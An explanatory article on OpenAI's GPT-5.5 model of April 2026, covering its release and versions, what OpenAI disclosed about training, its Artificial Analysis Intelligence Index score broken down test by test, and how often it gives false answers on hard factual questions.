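# GPT-5.5: OpenAI's April 2026 model, its test results, cost, safety and reception

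## What is GPT-5.5, and how was it released?

GPT-5.5 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on April 23, 2026. OpenAI built it mainly for computer work, such as writing and debugging code, researching online, analysing data and making documents and spreadsheets. The DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* classes it as a closed vision-language model, meaning it accepted images as well as text and customers could use it but not download it. At its release, it had the highest score, 60 points, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, after newer models superseded it.

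### How a model of this kind works

A language model processes text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. Its training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers measure success at this, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". They give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

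loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of one half would score 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it a probability of one tenth would score 2.30, so lower scores are better. The average score is called pretraining loss, cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has a lot of knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. A harness is the software around the finished model that feeds it information and connects it to tools. Raschka summarizes that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

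GPT-5.5 is a reasoning model, which means it can generate a long chain of thought, or intermediate working, before it answers. OpenAI trains its models to do this by reinforcement learning. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests, this training teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The reasoning effort setting controls how much intermediate working the model does. GPT-5.5 had five settings in testing: non-reasoning, low, medium, high and xhigh. Higher settings generally use more tokens, which take time and cost money, so a test score is hard to interpret without knowing the setting used.

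An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a file system. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can open and edit a software project's files, run the program, and use any error messages to decide what to change next. All of this text has to fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once.

Developers access a model from their own software through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other programs, and pay for the tokens they use. Testers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

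### Versions and plans

OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 under several names. In ChatGPT the model appeared as GPT-5.5 Thinking, while in Codex and the API it was simply GPT-5.5. A more expensive version, GPT-5.5 Pro, was for harder questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the launch post, sets out who could use which:

| Product | Who could use it | Start of release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking in ChatGPT | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans | April 23 |
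| GPT-5.5 Pro in ChatGPT | Pro, Business and Enterprise plans | April 23 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Edu and Go plans | April 23 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API | Developers, paying per token | April 24 |

"Pro" is the name of both a subscription and a model. Customers on the cheaper Plus plan got GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.5 Pro.

OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, meaning that it runs several lines of computation side by side on the same question while answering. OpenAI therefore treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, and tested Pro separately only where it judged that the extra computation could change the risk. OpenAI reported that Pro scored higher than the standard version on BrowseComp, a test of web research (90.1% against 84.4%),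 but slightly lower on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations (82.3% against 84.9%).

The context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once, was 400,000 tokens (roughly 300,000 English words) in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 1 million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in the API. Codex also had a Fast mode, which generated tokens 1.5 times as quickly at a higher price.

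### The release

Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 on their own work before its public release. A group of employees at Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI trains on, had early access for several weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). On April 23 OpenAI opened the model to paying subscribers. ChatGPT had over 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, according to company figures cited in Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026).

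Developers had to wait one day for API access. OpenAI said in its launch post that API deployments "require different safeguards" and that it was still working with partners and customers on the security requirements for serving the model at scale. Axios reported that the company was finishing additional cybersecurity guardrails. OpenAI did not say why the API needed different safeguards, but a likely reason is that developers build their own products on it, so OpenAI has less direct contact with the end users. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* called this a meaningful delay for business customers, since OpenAI had promised access "very soon" without naming a date. On April 24, OpenAI added both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro to the API and updated the system card to describe the extra safeguards.

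OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, which came out on March 5, according to Glitchwire. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 only a week before GPT-5.5, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 with advanced math, coding capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI compared the two models on more than a dozen benchmarks. The Next Web counted six OpenAI releases in under a year, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged at the press briefing that with so many models it was "probably getting hard to distinguish one from another", as Goldman reported. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters that day to expect the pace to increase and described the last few years as "surprisingly slow", according to Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

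### GPT-5.5 Instant

On May 5 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a different model from the one released in April. It belongs to a line of ChatGPT models that OpenAI runs at low reasoning effort. Its predecessor was GPT-5.3 Instant, as there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the April model GPT-5.5 Thinking to distinguish the two.

Instant scored well below the April model on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, with 38.4 against 51.8 after OpenAI's adjustment for answer length. In cybersecurity, OpenAI found that Instant closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking but was significantly weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking, mostly because it did poorly on long tasks. This held even when testers raised its reasoning effort to xhigh, well above the level that ChatGPT users got. Instant was nevertheless the first Instant model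 that OpenAI treated as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI therefore added safeguards.

Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, the new model made fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts, with the largest gain on medical, legal and financial questions. But it did worse on two kinds of disallowed content. On prompts that OpenAI had chosen because earlier models handled them badly, the share of acceptable responses fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content. OpenAI ran those tests without the filters around the model, and it applied an additional filter for graphic sexual material in ChatGPT. A score for "GPT-5.5" from the spring of 2026 could belong to either of the two models, so it is necessary to check which one the tester used.

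### What OpenAI disclosed about training

OpenAI published little about how it made GPT-5.5. The system card lists three broad sources of data: publicly available material from the internet, material obtained through partnerships, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. OpenAI says it filtered the data for quality, to reduce personal information, and to keep out harmful content. This passage appears almost word for word in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, so it describes OpenAI's general practice and includes hardly anything specific to GPT-5.5. The card's section on data and training does not give the size of the dataset or the model, or the amount of computation used.

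According to its launch post, OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 together with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, and used them both to train the model and to serve it to customers. In an email to employees reported by Key Context, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said the model was trained on the company's Blackwell chips. OpenAI says the joint design let GPT-5.5 produce each token as quickly as GPT-5.4 did, although larger and more capable models are often slower. Part of the speed came from Codex, which analysed weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among a chip's cores, making token generation more than 20% faster.

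Press reports also described GPT-5.5 as a newly pretrained base model codenamed "Spud", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed both points in separate interviews. Before the release, he said he thought of Spud as "a new base" and "a new pretrain", with perhaps two years of research behind it (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). On launch day, the same interviewer asked him whether GPT-5.5 was Spud, and he answered "Yes" (Big Technology Podcast, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats*, 2026). The interviewer then suggested that the improvement came from heavy reinforcement learning on specific tasks. Brockman disagreed and credited work on every stage, from pretraining and data collection to the way the model connects to the world. He compared it to building a car, where a great engine is of no use if the other parts are not as good.

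The Next Web's headline makes a stronger claim, that this was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which is less well supported. The article does not attribute the claim to anyone at OpenAI, and it is hard to reconcile with figures the company released seven months later. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5 predict text, using the loss measure described above. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

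In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the same data and finds that the slope changed in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Both analyses date the change to before GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have pretrained a new base model for GPT-5.3 or trained an old one further, and the loss figures alone are not enough to tell which.

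On Mowshowitz's reading of the figures, GPT-5.5's new base model scores close to GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in early 2025. If that is right, most of what GPT-5.5 could do and GPT-4.5 could not must have come from reasoning and other post-training, which this measure leaves out. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

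The cost of training GPT-5.5 is still unknown. On launch day, the Big Technology Podcast interviewer remarked to Brockman that OpenAI was not disclosing how much money or computation the training took, and Brockman gave neither figure. The November chart plots the models by date. Raschka welcomed it as rare transparency but would like a version with training computation on the horizontal axis.

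## How did GPT-5.5 score 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index?

Artificial Analysis tests language models from many developers and ranks them by ability, speed and price. The rankings are free to read, and the company makes its money from research subscriptions and private testing for businesses. Its investors include Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. The company's best-known ranking is the Intelligence Index, which is based on a weighted average of each model's scores on several benchmarks that the company runs itself.

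Before the launch, OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis access to GPT-5.5 at all five reasoning effort levels. The company's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) ranked it first with 60 points at xhigh, the highest level. At medium effort it scored 57, which only matched the previous leaders, so the record depended on using xhigh.

Until that day three companies had shared first place. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 in February 2026, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked first on six of the ten tests, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched that score in March, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 matched it in April. The tie was partly due to rounding. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the scores to one decimal place: 60.2 for GPT-5.5, 57.3 for Opus 4.7,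 57.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 56.8 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was therefore 2.9 points ahead of its nearest rival and 3.4 ahead of its predecessor.

### How the April 2026 index worked

GPT-5.5's score comes from version 4.0 of the index, released in January 2026. Leading models had come close to the maximum on several older tests, which made them hard to tell apart. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the best models scored 73 on the previous version and 50 or below on the new one. A score of 60 can therefore be compared only with other scores from the same version, and it is not a percentage of human ability or of tasks completed.

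The index combined ten tests in four categories:

| Test | Category | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Agents | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for office jobs | 16.7% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Agents | Solve a simulated phone customer's technical problem | 8.3% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Coding | Complete difficult jobs on a command line | 16.7% |
| SciCode | Coding | Write Python code for scientific problems, one step at a time | 8.3% |
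| AA-Omniscience | General | Recall facts, and decline to answer when unsure | 12.5% |
| AA-LCR | General | Answer questions that require reasoning over long documents | 6.25% |
| IFBench | General | Follow precise instructions about the form of an answer | 6.25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Science | Answer very hard academic questions | 12.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | 6.25% |
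| CritPt | Science | Solve research-level physics problems | 6.25% |

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* confirms that each category counted for a quarter of the total. The weights of the individual tests in the table are estimates, some firmer than others. The coding weights follow from published results. The website *AI Model Comparison* gives GPT-5.5 a Coding Index of 59.1. Counting its Terminal-Bench Hard score (60.6) twice as much as its SciCode score (56.1) produces exactly that figure, and the same ratio fits Opus 4.7's results. The science weights use the proportions that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for the next version of the index.

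The split within the agents and general categories is less certain. The weights shown fit the totals if GPT-5.5 scored about 27% on CritPt, which brings its total to 60.2, and Opus 4.7 scored about 12%, which brings its total to 57.3. A higher score for GPT-5.5 is plausible because it beat every model from outside OpenAI on that test. But other splits could also fit, so the calculations below are approximate.

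All models received the same instructions, without worked examples. Most of the tests marked each answer as either right or wrong, and when Artificial Analysis repeated a test, it averaged the attempts. Terminal-Bench Hard had 44 tasks, which included modernizing a program in the old language COBOL, installing Windows XP and breaking a cipher. A model could take up to 100 turns at the command line on each task, and its work had to pass every check for the task to count as a success.

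τ²-Bench Telecom, from the company Sierra, is closer to a phone call with customer support. Another language model played the customer, and both sides could act, so the model being tested sometimes had to talk the customer through a fix instead of making it. The result depended on the state of the simulated phone at the end, for example whether its mobile data worked. CritPt came from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, with contributions from more than 60 researchers. Its 70 problems went to the models without any agent software, and Artificial Analysis sent the answers to a grading server that the test's creators maintain.

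AA-Omniscience adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. A model that guesses instead of declining can therefore answer more questions correctly than another model and still score lower.

### Results on the ten tests

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have full results on most of the tests. For the other two models, some cells show only a limit inferred from their ranking. All four models ran at their highest listed settings.

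| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 60.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo, April 29) | 1777 | 1674 | 1753 | 1314 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 93.9% | about 87% | 88.6% | – |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 60.6% | below 60.6% | 51.5% | below 60.6% |
| SciCode | 56.1% | below 56.1% | 54.5% | above 56.1% |
| AA-Omniscience (score) | about 20 | about 6 | 26.2 | – |
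| AA-LCR | 74.3% | – | 70.3% | below 74.3% |
| IFBench | 75.9% | – | 58.6% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.3% | below 44.3% | 39.6% | above 44.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | below 93.5% | 91.4% | above 93.5% |
| CritPt | about 27% (estimate) | – | about 12% (estimate) | below GPT-5.5 |

GPT-5.5 came first on only two of the index's ten evaluations, Terminal-Bench Hard and GDPval-AA. On CritPt and AA-LCR, only other OpenAI models scored higher. Artificial Analysis credited OpenAI with the lead on five "headline evaluations", but that count includes CritPt and AA-LCR, as well as APEX-Agents-AA, a newer test that was not part of the index. GPT-5.5 also led on APEX-Agents-AA, which has 452 tasks from law, management consulting and investment banking (*WorkGenesis*, 2026), but that result did not count toward the 60.

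On three more tests GPT-5.5 came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The launch article does not name them, but they must be SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, since models other than Gemini beat GPT-5.5 on each of the remaining three. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded 81.2% on IFBench for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and 98.8% on τ²-Bench Telecom for GLM-4.7-Flash, from the Chinese company Z AI. On AA-Omniscience, Doroshenko lists Opus 4.7 at 26.17, while GPT-5.5 scored about 20. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but its hallucination rate of 86% meant that it got about 37% wrong.

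GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 on nine of the ten tests, if the CritPt estimate is right about which model scored higher. It led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on only four tests and trailed it on at least three.

### What an Elo score of 1785 means

Unlike the other tests, GDPval-AA gives a rating instead of a percentage. It uses 220 tasks that OpenAI published from its GDPval test. Each model works as an agent, with a command line and a web browser, and produces finished files. A separate language model then compares two models' files for the same task, with the models' names hidden, and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis used two judges during version 4.0, both Gemini models from Google.

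From many such comparisons the company calculates an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. The difference between two ratings, *d*, gives the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At launch, GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1785, about 30 points ahead of Opus 4.7, 100 ahead of GPT-5.4 and 470 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Under the formula, its expected win rate was about 54% against Opus 4.7, 64% against GPT-5.4 and 94% against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

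Ratings shift as new comparisons come in. By April 29, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had GPT-5.5 at 1777 (margin of error 1746 to 1812) and Opus 4.7 at 1753 (1712 to 1793). These ranges overlap so much that the two models were effectively tied. Gemini was at 1314, a gap far too large to be chance.

Reasoning effort affected scores almost as much as which company made the model. GPT-5.5 scored 1757 at high effort, 1655 at medium, 1447 at low and 1317 with reasoning turned off. Without reasoning, it did about as well on these office tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

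A high rating means that the judge preferred a model's work to that of other models. It doesn't measure whether an employer could have used the work or how it compared with a professional's. In April the company measured other models against GPT-5.1 without reasoning, which it had fixed at 1000. It changed the reference point to human experts in June. The rating also can't be compared with the 84.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 on its own version of GDPval, which uses a different kind of score.

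OpenAI may also have had an advantage on GDPval because it designed the test. Every developer had access to the public tasks, but OpenAI chose what counted as good office work when it wrote them. The results are only weak evidence of such an advantage. Claude Opus 4.7 came within a few points of GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model, was level with GPT-5.4. Google's own model did poorly even though the judges were Google's.

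### Which gains raised the score from 57 to 60?

GPT-5.5 scored 3.4 points more than GPT-5.4 on the index. The launch article names AA-Omniscience (up 14 points) and τ²-Bench Telecom (up 7) as the largest improvements. The obvious way to find their effect on the total is to multiply each gain by the weight of its test:

- AA-Omniscience: 14 × 12.5% = 1.75 points
- τ²-Bench Telecom: 7 × 8.3% = 0.6 points

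Together these would explain about 2.3 of the 3.4 points, though the first figure is probably too high. The June version of the index split AA-Omniscience into two components instead of using its score directly. One was the share of questions the model answered correctly, and the other was the share of questions it didn't know on which it avoided a false answer. The April totals fit only if the index already worked this way. If it had used the score directly, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 would have been more than 3.6 points, even before adding its advantage on CritPt, but the actual lead was 2.9.

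The difference matters because the AA-Omniscience score exaggerates gains in knowledge. When a model that nearly always guesses learns one more answer, it gains a point for the correct answer and stops losing a point for the wrong one, so its score rises by almost 2 for each percentage point of accuracy. Artificial Analysis attributed GPT-5.5's 14-point gain mostly to knowledge, with a modest reduction in hallucination. That suggests accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points, which would add around half a point to the index. By this estimate, the two largest gains account for only about a third of the index's rise.

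The improvement on GDPval-AA probably contributed more than either. To include an Elo rating in an average, the company has to turn it into a percentage, and the formula that *WorkGenesis* gives for a later version of the test is:

(Elo − 500) / 2000 × 100%

Applied to the April ratings, this gives GPT-5.5 about 64% and GPT-5.4 about 59%. At a weight of 16.7%, the difference of 5 percentage points adds about 0.9 points to the index. The other seven tests, including Terminal-Bench Hard, which had the same weight as GDPval-AA, account for the remaining 1.4 points or so. The gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was therefore spread fairly widely and not limited to the two headline improvements.

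### Where the lead over Claude and Gemini came from

The same method shows that GPT-5.5's lead of about three points over each of its two rivals had quite different causes.

GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 3.0 points on the index because of its score on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. Its lead on that test was more than 460 Elo points, which converts to 23 percentage points and added about 3.9 points to the difference on the index. Gemini was therefore slightly ahead on the other nine tests taken together. Even if GDPval-AA counted for only 12.5% of the index, half of its category's weight, it would account for nearly the whole lead.

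Against Opus 4.7, GDPval-AA made almost no difference. These are the approximate contributions to GPT-5.5's lead:

| Test | Contribution to the lead over Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | +1.5 |
| IFBench | +1.1 |
| CritPt (estimate) | +0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.6 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA | +0.3 |
| AA-LCR | +0.2 |
| SciCode | +0.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | +0.1 |
| AA-Omniscience | −2.4 |
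| **Total** | **+2.9** |

GPT-5.5 would have led Opus 4.7 by more than five points if the two had tied on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.5 gained about 0.7 points on that test by answering more questions correctly but lost about 3.1 by giving false answers more often. The size of its lead depended heavily on how much weight Artificial Analysis gave to false answers. If the test's full 12.5% share of the index had gone to avoiding false answers, and none to knowledge, Opus 4.7 would have finished about a point ahead.

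### Is three points a meaningful gap?

Some of the gap could be luck, because a model's answers vary between runs. The risk is greatest on Terminal-Bench Hard, which had a high weight and few tasks. The company ran each model three times on its 44 tasks, for 132 attempts per model. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 80 of these and Opus 4.7 on 68. Those 12 extra successes accounted for half of GPT-5.5's lead on the index.

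If every attempt were independent, chance could shift the gap between the two models on this test by 12 percentage points in either direction (a 95% confidence interval), or 2 points on the index. The shift in a second run would probably be smaller, because a model passes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. The other tests add only a little uncertainty, because most of them had more questions or less weight. GPT-5.5 would therefore probably have stayed ahead of Opus 4.7 if the company had run the same ten tests again. The half-point spread between the three models that had been tied at 57 is too small to rank them.

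The choice of tests matters more than luck. Artificial Analysis later dropped two of the ten tests. It removed IFBench in June because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough, although GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were 17 percentage points apart on it and it supplied over a third of GPT-5.5's overall lead. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, calling it saturated, and gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions to prevent gaming. Developers can train on published questions, by accident or on purpose, and most of the April tests were public. In the June version, which had harder agent tasks and weighted them more heavily, GPT-5.5 scored 55 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46. The gap between them had grown from three points to nine, although neither model had changed.

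An average also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tested whether a single ability could explain models' results on twelve benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs. It used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. Each group reflects a shared factor, and a test's loading shows how closely its scores follow that factor, with values near 1 meaning very closely. Terminal-Bench Hard had a loading of 0.82 on one factor, GPQA Diamond 0.95 on another, and CritPt 0.99 on a third. The factors may well be correlated, since better models tend to improve at everything, but skill at command-line work is a poor guide to skill at research physics.

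GLM-4.7-Flash is an extreme example of how differently a model can perform on two tests in the agents category. It had the best score of any model on τ²-Bench Telecom, almost 5 percentage points above GPT-5.5, but its rating on GDPval-AA, which tests office tasks, was only 837. By the Elo formula, GPT-5.5 would beat it in more than 99 of 100 comparisons on those tasks.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) measured how well the index predicts a model's result on a test the user has not seen. Using data on 605 model configurations from September 2026, it set aside each of fourteen tests in turn and compared how well different methods predicted the missing results. The index scored 0.883 for predicting how well models did overall, close to the 0.904 of the paper's own method. It scored only 0.351 for predicting each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, compared with 0.483 for the paper's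 method. The index had an advantage because it kept its usual inputs, which could include the test being predicted.

The index was therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were all far better than most alternatives in April 2026, but much weaker evidence about which of the three to choose. For spreadsheets and reports, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had much higher GDPval-AA ratings than Gemini. For scientific questions, Gemini led slightly on three of the four relevant tests, while GPT-5.5 was stronger on physics research problems. A user who needed a model to admit when it did not know something had reason to prefer Opus 4.7, despite its lower total score.

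## How often does GPT-5.5 state things that are false?

GPT-5.5 gave false answers to about 37% of hard factual questions that it had to answer from memory. This figure is calculated from its results on AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test in Artificial Analysis's index. When GPT-5.5 didn't know an answer, it guessed far more often than its main rivals. Press reports often quoted a much higher figure, 86%, which measures something narrower. Neither this test nor OpenAI's own gives an error rate for everyday use.

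### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then rewrote or removed ambiguous ones. The remaining questions were tested on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. Each question has one short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Another asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

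The model gets no documents, web search or other tools, and is instructed to be clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second language model then sorts each reply into one of four groups. On a question about coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as declining. Some answers graded as wrong may be near misses. In one example, "1.5" counts as wrong because the full version number is "1.5.0".

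Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these counts:

- accuracy = right / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)
- net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A guess with probability *p* of being right changes the net score by *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the average score only when *p* is above one half. A guess with a 40% chance of being right would lose 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer would lose nothing. On a test that counts only correct answers, the same guess would gain 0.4 points on average, and any guess with a chance of being right would raise the average score.

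This scoring can also rank a useless model highly. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

### What the 86% means

GPT-5.5's record accuracy of 57% is a share of all the questions, while its hallucination rate of 86% is a share of only those it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported much lower hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.7 (36%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (50%). For every 100 questions, GPT-5.5's results work out as follows:

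- It answered about 57 correctly, which leaves 43.
- It answered 86% of those 43, or about 37, wrongly.
- It declined the other 6 or got them only partly right.
- Subtracting 37 from 57 gives its net score of 20.

Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*, defines the rate the same way and lists a net score of 33 for Gemini. Each model's net score and hallucination rate together give a rough estimate of how many questions it got right and wrong. The row for GPT-5.4 uses figures reported by the website Aigazine, about 50% accuracy and 89% hallucination.

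| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 6 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 26 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 | 29% |

(Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Some press coverage mistook the 86% for a share of all answers. Xpert.Digital defined it as how often the model confidently gives an incorrect answer, but GPT-5.5 did that on 37% of the questions in this test. The 57% and 86% can't be shares of the same total, since they add up to more than 100%. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divided 86 by 57 and concluded that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about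 0.65. The ratio for Opus 4.7 is about 0.43, so GPT-5.5's is about 1.5 times as high, not 2.4 times as the article claims.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reported the numbers correctly but judged that GPT-5.5 looked more like a step backward than forward in admitting uncertainty. That is a fair comparison with Claude and Gemini, but GPT-5.5 gave about seven fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.4.

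A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis later recorded 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The last column of the table is probably more useful than the hallucination rate to someone who has just received an answer. When GPT-5.5 gave an answer that was either right or wrong, it was wrong 39% of the time, against 30% for Opus. These percentages apply to obscure facts, and all three models would do better on well-known ones.

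Compared with Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the test could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 would then score about 39 and overtake Opus at 36, though Gemini would still lead with 44. If the test deducted three points, GPT-5.5 would fall to about −53, Opus to −13 and Gemini to −12, all worse than a model that never answered. These calculations assume that the models would answer the same way under any penalty.

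### Why would a model guess so often?

OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models' false statements originate in pretraining. The paper appeared in *Nature* the day before GPT-5.5's release. A model can learn spelling from its regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can only know it by having seen it. In a simplified setting, they prove that the share of such facts a pretrained model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of them wrong.

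Later training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know. But developers choose between models largely on tests that treat declining to answer as failure. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors. OpenAI endorsed this explanation in *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025).

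The theory gives a good reason why models in general guess, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 probably comes from differences in how the companies trained them. Anthropic and Google compete on the same accuracy tests, yet their models declined to answer much more often. Live in the Future therefore goes too far when it calls GPT-5.5 the clearest confirmation of the theory so far.

Overconfidence also occurs in other companies' models. Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. They tried this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them three or nine points.

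A model can also state something false by accepting a question that makes no sense. BullshitBench has 100 such questions, including one about how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder reports results from Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, a company that ranks AI models. GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of the questions, roughly the same as GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro on only about 35%. Claude models did best. Gostev's explanation is that reasoning models often use the extra thinking to justify the nonsense. The results make it doubtful that paying for Pro protects against this kind of error.

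### OpenAI's test on conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. It reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI said the second improvement was smaller because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response.

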